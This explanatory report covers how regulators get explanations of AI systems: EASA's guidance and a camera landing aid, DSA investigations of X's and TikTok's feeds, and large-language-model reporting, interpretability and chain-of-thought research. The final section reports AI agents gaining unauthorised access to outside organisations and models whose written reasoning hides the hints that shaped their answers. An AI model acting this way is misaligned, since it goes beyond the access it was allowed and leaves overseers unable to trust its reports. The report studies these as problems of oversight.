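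An experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft between the gate and the runway displays its planned route, which the pilots confirm before the aircraft moves. The design also calls for the system to report its goals and constraints to the pilots in real time, and to keep a more detailed log for maintenance staff.

The explanation also has to be valid. EASA's concept paper gives a page of advice on how much detail to provide, but only one sentence on making sure that the explanation is true, and it suggests no method for doing so. A developer could follow the advice on clarity and timing and still provide an explanation that misdescribes the network.

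The requirements for warnings are more concrete. The system must check whether its inputs are within the operating limits and its outputs within the expected performance, as well as the confidence level of those outputs. It must warn the crew of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act, and crew training must cover how to respond.

Recording must start automatically, no later than the system itself. For accident investigations, the data must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to show where cooperation between the crew and the system failed, which may require voice recordings or images of the pilots' actions. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. The developer must also supply the tools for reading the data, whereas Exponent had to examine the Cruise crash with Cruise's own viewer. Airlines also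 need records to check that they are using the system safely, and developers need them to find out whether conditions in service have drifted from those in the training data.

### A camera that finds the runway

The most complete example in the concept paper is a landing aid from Daedalean, which EASA describes as a Zurich-based start-up. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, Daedalean and EASA worked together on two studies, one on landing guidance and one on detecting other aircraft. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the first study had established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible.

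The landing aid is for small aircraft flying in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in pictures from a camera in the nose. Conventional software then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and its distance from the correct approach path. The pilot sees this guidance on a display and flies the aircraft, so EASA places the system at Level 1A. Connecting the system to an autopilot would raise the level and make more severe failures possible.

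For its evidence on the data, Daedalean first had people mark the runway's four corners in every training image. Others checked the marks using a standard sampling method. The company split the images by runway and by landing, so that the tests did not rely only on runways the network had been trained on. A separate group prepared the test images, and nobody labelled them until the test phase, to keep the developers from adjusting the network to suit the test, even unintentionally.

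The developers trained the network repeatedly on different parts of the data and checked that no small part had a large effect on the result. They calculated how an error in the corners would affect the estimated position. On test flights, they compared the guidance with satellite positioning and, where available, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway.

Daedalean used saliency maps to explain the network to engineers. These maps can show whether the network relies on the runway or on something beside it, such as a building. The pilot gets a simpler explanation, an enlarged picture of the runway on the display with the corners marked where the network has placed them. If the corners are right, the guidance should be accurate. The pilot can also see if the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway.

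This picture is useful because the designers limited the network to a task that a person can check by eye. It shows the pilot whether the network has found the runway, but not how it did so. A pilot would notice if the network placed the corners on a taxiway, but probably not if it misplaced them slightly on a distant runway.

The system therefore also estimates its uncertainty, whether caused by poor images or by a lack of similar images in training. It switches off its guidance when the uncertainty is high or an image is too unlike the training data.

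EASA concludes that the landing aid can fully meet the objectives for safety analysis, learning assurance and explainability, and needs no additional protection. However, EASA was assessing a demonstration project, not issuing a certificate, and it records several gaps. The project did not write out and check a complete set of requirements, which the agency calls a central part of any real assessment. The test flights used commercial computer hardware that was not certified for aircraft. EASA's account describes only how the developers would test the converted network on certified hardware.

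Another difficulty is that, according to EASA, the system could contribute to failures classed as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. In large aircraft, this normally requires level B software, which the agency will not yet accept for a neural network. Small aircraft can often qualify with a lower level.

The recording plan also seems weaker than the general requirement. It allows a system with little storage to keep only its outputs, or only the moments when it was uncertain or disagreed with another sensor. Storage is a real constraint, because the network's colour images measure 512 by 512 pixels, and ten uncompressed images a second would fill about 28 gigabytes an hour. But if the network were confidently wrong at an airfield with no other sensor to contradict it, a recorder that kept only moments of uncertainty or disagreement could miss the error. With only the outputs, investigators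 would see the wrong corners but not the image that produced them.

### Can good evidence make up for a partial explanation?

EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a complex network's inner design transparent enough. It relies on evidence about data, tests and operating limits, together with safeguards, to make up for much of what remains unexplained.

Testing alone cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough. If a landing aid completes 3,000 independent approaches without a serious error, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 10 million, roughly the standard per flight hour for hazardous failures in large aircraft, would take about 30 million approaches without a serious error. Counting every image from each approach as a separate test does not solve the problem, because images of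 the same runway on the same afternoon are not independent.

Safeguards reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network makes a serious error once in 1,000 approaches, the automatic monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, and the pilot misses one in 100 of the errors that get past the monitor. An error then goes unnoticed once in 10 million approaches. But this assumes the three fail independently. If the errors happen mostly in haze, which makes it hard for the pilot to see the runway, she might miss one in five, and the rate rises to one in 500,000.

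Tests can also share a fault with the training data, as they did in the invented bank's fraud model. If every runway in Daedalean's images had the same style of painted markings, the network might learn to detect the markings rather than the runway. It would then pass every test but fail at an airfield with different markings. The monitor might not catch this, since the rest of the image would look normal. A saliency map could reveal the problem before the first flight, if someone recognised what it meant. Explanation methods can therefore reveal faults that the other evidence misses, even when they explain the network only partly.

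The substitution is most convincing for a system like this one, which only advises a pilot who can look out of the window. It would be much less convincing if the same network were connected to an autopilot flying in cloud. EASA does not yet accept the evidence as sufficient at levels A and B, which is consistent with this difference.

Where a developer cannot fully meet the objectives for explainability or learning assurance, the agency expects "safety risk mitigation". This could be a switch that lets the pilot turn the system off, or a monitor that shuts off the network and hands over to a conventional backup. The monitor is similar to the circuit breakers proposed as a condition of waivers in banking. Such measures cannot replace a safety or security assessment. A system is more likely to need mitigation the more authority it has and the more critical its function is.

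### Objections, and the rules still to come

In its concept paper, EASA limits how critical a network's function can be and asks for backups when the network cannot be explained well enough. This partly answers a pilot who might object that a network nobody can fully explain does not belong in a cockpit. The pilot could still reply that a backup helps only if something detects the failure.

Developers also complain that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. Werner (2026) makes this point in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* and proposes some tools and processes. The agency concedes that current technology may not meet some of its objectives, and plans to add methods as they emerge from research projects, industry standards and certification work. This approach leaves room for better methods, but until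 EASA adds them, developers cannot be sure which evidence will be enough.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. The EU AI Act leaves aircraft certification to aviation law, and EASA presents the proposal as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal was meant to prepare for requirements on AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

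EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person in charge may be elsewhere or absent altogether. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has studied the same landing aid. Daedalean says the FAA wrote its 140-page report of 2022 to find out whether the W-shaped process could meet its aims for a future certification policy, and to assess the camera system as a backup to other navigation equipment, which would be a low-risk first use of AI. EASA's account of the landing aid relies heavily on that report, so the two agencies share much of their evidence. The FAA's study was groundwork for a policy, while EASA has moved on to proposing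 rules.

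## Social media: explaining recommendation algorithms to the European Commission

The European Commission examines social media feeds that millions of people already use and that companies keep changing, whereas EASA examines an AI system before it flies. The Commission's powers come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X and TikTok.

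### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has too many posts to score them all for every user, so its software first picks a set of candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar people liked. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in different ways. The software multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals.

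Suppose a video app gives a weight of 1 to watching a video to the end, 2 to a like, 5 to a share and −10 to a tap on "not interested". It has to choose between a cooking video and one about extreme dieting.

| | Cooking video | Diet video | Diet video, after she has watched several like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she watches to the end | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance of a like | 10% | 5% | 5% |
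| Chance of a share | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

At first the app ranks the cooking video above the diet video. Once the user has watched a few diet videos to the end, it ranks the diet video higher. If she watches that too, the next diet video will score higher still, although nobody wrote a rule to fill her feed with them.

If she asked why she had received a particular video, a truthful answer could be that she had watched similar ones. A supervisor could not learn from that answer, or from the code, whether diet videos made up 5% or 50% of her feed that week. The code contains the weights and the sum, but the probabilities come from a trained model and depend on her viewing history and on what other people have uploaded. To find out what the app does to a 15-year-old who lingers on diet videos, someone has to test it or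 look at records of real feeds.

### What the Commission can demand

Five provisions of the DSA bear most directly on explanation.

| Provision | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service poses to society, including those from its recommendation system, and reduce them |
| Article 37 | Pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation |
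| Article 40 | Explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms on request, and give data to authorities and approved researchers |
| Article 69 | Give inspectors access to its algorithms, IT systems and data handling, and explain them |
| Article 72 | Give access to its databases and algorithms for monitoring, explain them, and keep documents if ordered to |

Unlike an authority seeking source code under the AI Act, the Commission does not have to exhaust other tests first. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, it can also record the company's explanations. Such a record might have settled the dispute over which video Cruise showed to California's DMV.

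The duty to explain testing may be the most useful part of Article 40. Before a platform changes its feed, it often tries the change on a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The results are better evidence of the feed's effects than most outsiders can gather. *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms*, published by CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for AI expertise, describes a project that reviewed the possible ways to study these effects and concluded that the companies' own methods were best. CEIMIA proposed letting external researchers test worrying claims inside the companies.

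The yearly auditors need similar access, including to the platform's testing environments. The platform chooses and pays the organisation they work for, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. But the DSA, like the AI Act, does not define an adequate explanation. In practice, the Commission has found it easier to fault a company's risk assessment than its explanation of its algorithm.

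### How investigators test a feed

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in 2023, provides technical help with these investigations. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials keep their specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. The general methods are public, and *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes many of them. Current and former Joint Research Centre staff wrote it in a personal capacity.

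Investigators usually need several kinds of evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) divides it into policies, processes and outcomes. For the invented video app, a policy document might limit how many similar videos can appear in a row. Interviews with engineers could establish who chose the limit and whether anyone objected. Neither would show which videos users receive, so investigators must also measure outcomes.

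Investigators can test how viewing affects recommendations by using simulated accounts, which software operates according to a script. An investigator could create 200 pairs of accounts with the same stated age, country, language and type of phone. Both accounts in a pair skip every video after five seconds, except that one watches diet videos to the end. If diet videos then make up 30% of the feeds of the accounts that watched them and 4% of the other accounts' feeds, the difference is probably due to the viewing. The investigator should also include some pairs in which both accounts behave identically, to show how much feeds differ by chance.

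The investigator could next have the first group tap "not interested" on every diet video for a day. If the share fell from 30% to 10% but was back at 28% a week later, the investigator could conclude, without access to the code, that the button has only a temporary effect.

Panigutti and colleagues describe a study in which Boeker and colleagues used twin accounts in this way on TikTok. Boeker's team varied the accounts' language, location and responses to videos, and found that following another account influenced the recommendations most.

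Investigators can test a platform's explanations too. Andreou and colleagues placed their own adverts on Facebook, so they knew whom they had targeted and could compare this with what Facebook told users under "Why am I seeing this?". They found that the explanations were often incomplete. The researchers in the FinRegLab study had no known correct answers to check explanations of their credit models against.

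Simulated accounts don't get bored or upset as real users do, and a platform that detects them may treat them differently. Platform data can show how many real teenagers have feeds full of diet videos, which simulated accounts cannot, but the platform usually extracts the data and could leave something out. Investigators can therefore be more confident when both kinds of evidence agree.

### X: three years of questions

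The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023, covering several subjects, including the risks from X's recommendation system. On 17 January 2025 it made three further demands. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was using them to examine recent changes to the algorithm and the prominence of certain accounts.

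X had until 15 February to hand over internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it. It also had to preserve documents about future changes until the end of 2025, unless the investigation finished sooner. Finally, the Commission asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces other software can use to retrieve its content. According to the Commission's statement, published by EU Reporter, this access would allow "direct fact-finding on content moderation and virality of accounts".

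The three demands work best together. Suppose one politician's posts start reaching three times as many people. The API data would show the jump, but the politician might have been in the news. If internal documents showed that X had changed its ranking weights that morning, that change would be a more likely cause. Investigators could then check whether similar accounts also reached more people. Without the preservation order, X could have deleted the documents before anyone knew which date mattered.

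The Commission has not published X's replies, so outsiders cannot judge how well the company explained its system.

The case has led to one penalty so far, which did not concern the ranking of posts. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers, as IT-Online reported. The finding on data access comes closest to one about explanation, because researchers need data to check what a platform says about itself. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and data access and gave it six months to do so, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge, and a Commission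 spokesman responded that the Commission had "a solid case", according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

While the Commission was investigating X's recommendation system, X announced that it would switch to one based on Grok, the AI model behind its chatbot. Users had also been able to make the chatbot produce sexualised images of real people, including children. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a second investigation, into the risks of adding Grok's functions to X, and extended the first to cover the new recommendation system (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

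Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X should have assessed the risks of its chatbot, Grok, before releasing it. X did not assess Grok in any of its three yearly risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also argues that platforms should not be able to decide which connected services their reports cover. A supervisor that tests an explanation for accuracy may still not notice that it leaves out a whole system.

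In early December 2026, the Grok investigation was still open and the Commission had not reached a finding on X's feed. Officials described the Commission's November findings about TikTok's feed as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

### TikTok: a risk report that left out the sequence

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Investigators focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules and might be harmless one at a time.

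Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The Commission concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

The finding rests partly on TikTok's inadequate explanation, though not on a refusal to answer questions. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm people. However, Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found little in the report about what the feed shows after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. TikTok gave one set of ratings to the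 broad category "Online Engagement Risks", so a reader cannot tell how it rated rabbit holes or how the rating differs for children and adults.

TikTok's evidence that its safeguards work has a similar gap. Its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, breaks up runs of similar videos that TikTok's rules allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, removals don't measure how well dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove. For the tools that users control, TikTok measured how many people used them, but not whether their feeds changed.

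TikTok probably had better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could have measured how well the changes worked by comparing this group with everyone else. Under Article 40, a platform has to explain this kind of test if the Commission asks.

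TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time and to give more weight to what users say they want. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm but has not said what they should involve. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, recommends an independent audit with published results.

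### What published ranking code can show

X has published more of its code than most platforms. It released much of its ranking software in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and code for the Grok-based version in January 2026.

Published code is good for finding deliberate rules. Readers of the 2023 release soon noticed a label that identified posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner. A Twitter engineer said the label was only for collecting statistics, and the company removed it. Tests with simulated accounts might never have revealed the label.

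But Twitter left out the training data and the model's trained parameters, so nobody could use the release to reproduce a real feed. Outsiders also could not confirm that the company was running the code it had published. The switch to Grok may leave them fewer written rules to examine. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the new model replaced complex rules about toxic posts with simpler feedback loops.

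Tests and platform data are more useful than code for studying a recommendation algorithm's effects, such as whether teenagers get long runs of diet videos. To establish intent, such as whether someone ordered a boost for one account, investigators need the code that was running, the record of changes and the internal messages.

Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University, says in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* that "a lot of auditing is conjecture" and that outside audits cannot succeed without openness from platforms. The Commission already had TikTok's internal documents and data, which most outside researchers lack, so her view doesn't necessarily contradict the official's remark about not needing TikTok's algorithm.

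### Trade secrets and manipulation

Platforms object that if they disclose a ranking system, competitors could copy it, and spammers and propagandists could learn to exploit it. Twitter gave the risk of exploitation as a reason for withholding parts of its code in 2023.

Both objections are stronger against publication than against disclosure to the Commission. Officials have a duty of professional secrecy and must take trade secrets and the security of the service into account when they use a platform's data. A company can keep a secret from the public and still show it to the authority, as in the Dun & Bradstreet credit-scoring case. A platform can remove confidential passages from its public risk report if it gives the Commission the full version. If a researcher's request for data would expose a secret, the platform can ask to change the request, but it must propose another way to provide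 what the researcher needs.

TikTok, for example, does not disclose how much repetition its dispersion system allows. If the limit were three similar videos in a row and TikTok published it, someone promoting extreme diets could disguise every fourth video as something else. TikTok could instead give the limit to the Commission in confidence and publish how often users receive long runs of similar videos. Parents and researchers would learn more from that figure than from the limit, and spammers would gain little from it.

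The Commission has kept its test methods secret. TikTok can challenge the evidence, but outside researchers cannot yet check whether the 20,000 videos were a fair sample or whether the simulated behaviour, if the Commission used any, resembled that of real users. If the Commission finds a breach, it will have to publish its decision, though it may leave out confidential details.

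## Large language models: model reports, interpretability research and written reasoning

The European Commission also supervises the developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. While TikTok's algorithm only chooses videos, a language model can draft a contract, summarise a suspicious payment for a bank or carry out a long series of tasks on a computer, so its developer cannot test every use in advance.

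Supervisors mostly receive reports on how a developer built and tested its model. They could learn more about why a model gave an answer from interpretability research, which traces the activity inside the model that leads to its output. Another possible source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

### The reports that the EU requires

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Many developers meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, but they can also show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the code's transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter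 covers only the most advanced.

Under the transparency chapter, a developer completes a form for each model, documenting its architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Companies that build products on the model receive some of this information, and the Commission's AI Office can request the rest. The form does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

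The safety and security report contains more of an argument, because the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining systemic risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over the model. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that have signed the code must give the AI Office this report before they put a model on the market, and it also covers how they identified and analysed these risks.

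The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Readers can use these to check what a score means, for instance whether an answer the developer counted as a refusal really withheld the dangerous information. But if a model fails in one case out of 100, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a failure.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

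The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, Article 92 of the Act allows the office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The office can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

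The office may not have the staff to use all these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its release. A company that does not answer can receive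 a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaching the duties themselves is 3% of annual turnover.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

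Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed, explain why they removed it, and keep the full version for five years.

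SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state a standard for checking reports. Developers that break the reporting rules can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until the beginning of 2027, so no developer has yet had to file a report under it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the act, and an Illinois law that starts at the same time, will set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than California's usual one. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

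| Document | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | AI Office on request; some parts go to companies building on the model | Ready when the model goes on the market |
| EU safety and security report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |
| California transparency report | The public | Before deployment |
| California summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | State emergency services office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
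| California incident report | State emergency services office | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York incident report | State authorities | Within 72 hours, from 2027 |

### Has an authority judged a report inadequate?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly ruled a developer's model report or transparency report inadequate. The nearest thing to such a ruling concerns documents about incidents.

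In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and had sent them formal requests. The office had not concluded that either company broke the law.

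The office may find it hard to reach that conclusion, because the AI Act has an exemption for research and testing. One lawyer told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover models still in development. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission also told Soares that developers of the most advanced models have duties from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

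The law is also unclear about which incidents a developer must report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that it was reportable, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. OpenAI did report it, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry.

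California has made a stronger accusation, though no court has ruled on it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A ruling could establish how much a developer must tell investigators, but might not settle what an SB 53 report should contain.

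### Finding features inside a model

All these documents describe a model from the outside. To explain an individual answer, researchers have to work with the model's internal activity.

A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and updates that list at each of its layers. A researcher can record every number but can learn little from any one of them, because the model stores far more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept is therefore spread over many numbers, and a single number may rise for legal language, for Korean text and for lists of ingredients.

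Researchers separate the concepts by training a second network on recordings of the model's activity. This network learns to reproduce the recorded numbers by adding together patterns, called features, from a very large collection, and its training penalises it for using many at once. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of them are about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".

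A feature's label is a judgement and can be wrong. A feature labelled "Texas" might respond to any southern US state and seem specific to Texas only because the researchers looked at just the 20 examples that activate it most strongly. They can check the label by looking at examples that activate the feature more weakly, and by testing whether the feature affects the model's answers in the way the label suggests.

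### Tracing an answer with an attribution graph

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) addressed this with attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output. They applied the method to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The researchers start by replacing a hard-to-read block of calculations in each layer of the model with features that imitate its output. The imitation is imperfect, so they add a correction, called an error node, wherever the features' output differs from the original block's on the prompt they are studying. They also fix the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on, at the values it had for that prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the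 original model for that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another can be calculated by simple multiplication.

One example comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the whole fact or worked out the state first. The graph shows a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital and lead to "Austin".

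Invented numbers can show how the researchers calculate the links. Suppose a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" receives a total input of 5.

| Source | Activity | Weight of the link | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Name a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Other features | | | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.6 |

The Texas feature contributes almost half of the total, and 12% comes from activity that the features do not explain. The researchers repeat the calculation for every active feature, which gives a graph with far too many links to read. They then remove the links that have little effect on the answer and group similar features together.

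The graph comes from the replacement, so it is still a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing features in the original model while it runs. Suppressing the Texas features made the model less likely to answer "Austin", and putting in California features instead made it answer "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as removing the career break from a job applicant's data, except that it changes a step inside the model. A good test also makes an equally large change to an unrelated feature, since any big disturbance might alter the answer.

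### How often tracing works

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among the successes. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, so the figure is a rough guide to what a supervisor could expect.

A supervisor might get worse results, because the method is slow and works best on short text. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. A record of an AI agent's work can be hundreds of thousands of words long. Automated tools can reduce the reading, but someone has to check the tools.

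Because the researchers fix the model's attention, the graph also shows what information the model took from an earlier word but not why it used that word rather than another. If the important step was in that selection, or in the error nodes, the graph will not show it. Without the error nodes, the best replacement for the small research model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

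A partial trace can still show that a model's own account is false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the researchers found one path that estimated the total and another that computed its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It probably learned this explanation from text written by people, separately from how it learned to add.

### Planting a hint to test the written reasoning

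In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it might be more reliable. It is also written in ordinary language, which any examiner can read without special tools.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a hint pointing to one of the options. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others would worry a supervisor more, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers recorded whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and counted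 how often it did.

A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, so the researchers corrected for that. Suppose that on questions with four options, a model given the hint switches to the hinted option 200 times and to the other two options it had not first chosen 40 times in total. Chance accounts for about 20 switches to each of those two, and presumably for about 20 of the 200, so the hint caused about 180. If the reasoning mentions the hint 45 times, the rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%.

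| Hints acknowledged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 25% | 39% |
| Hints involving misconduct | 20% | 29% |

Both models therefore left out the hint in most cases where it had changed their answer. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a supervisor who took length as a sign of openness would have been misled.

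In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so reading that reasoning would have been a very poor way to detect the behaviour.

### Newer results on written reasoning

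Results from 2026 vary more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose parameters are public. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged a hint that influenced the answer in 40% to 90% of cases. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A supervisor therefore cannot apply a figure from one developer's model to another's.

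In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young also applied three methods of detecting acknowledgements to the same reasoning texts and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. The methods differ on borderline cases, such as a text that mentions the professor's opinion without indicating that it mattered. A developer that reports only one rate should state how it counted such cases.

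His keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. This affects what supervisors should ask for, because several companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. An examiner with the same access as a customer could miss most of what is in the full text.

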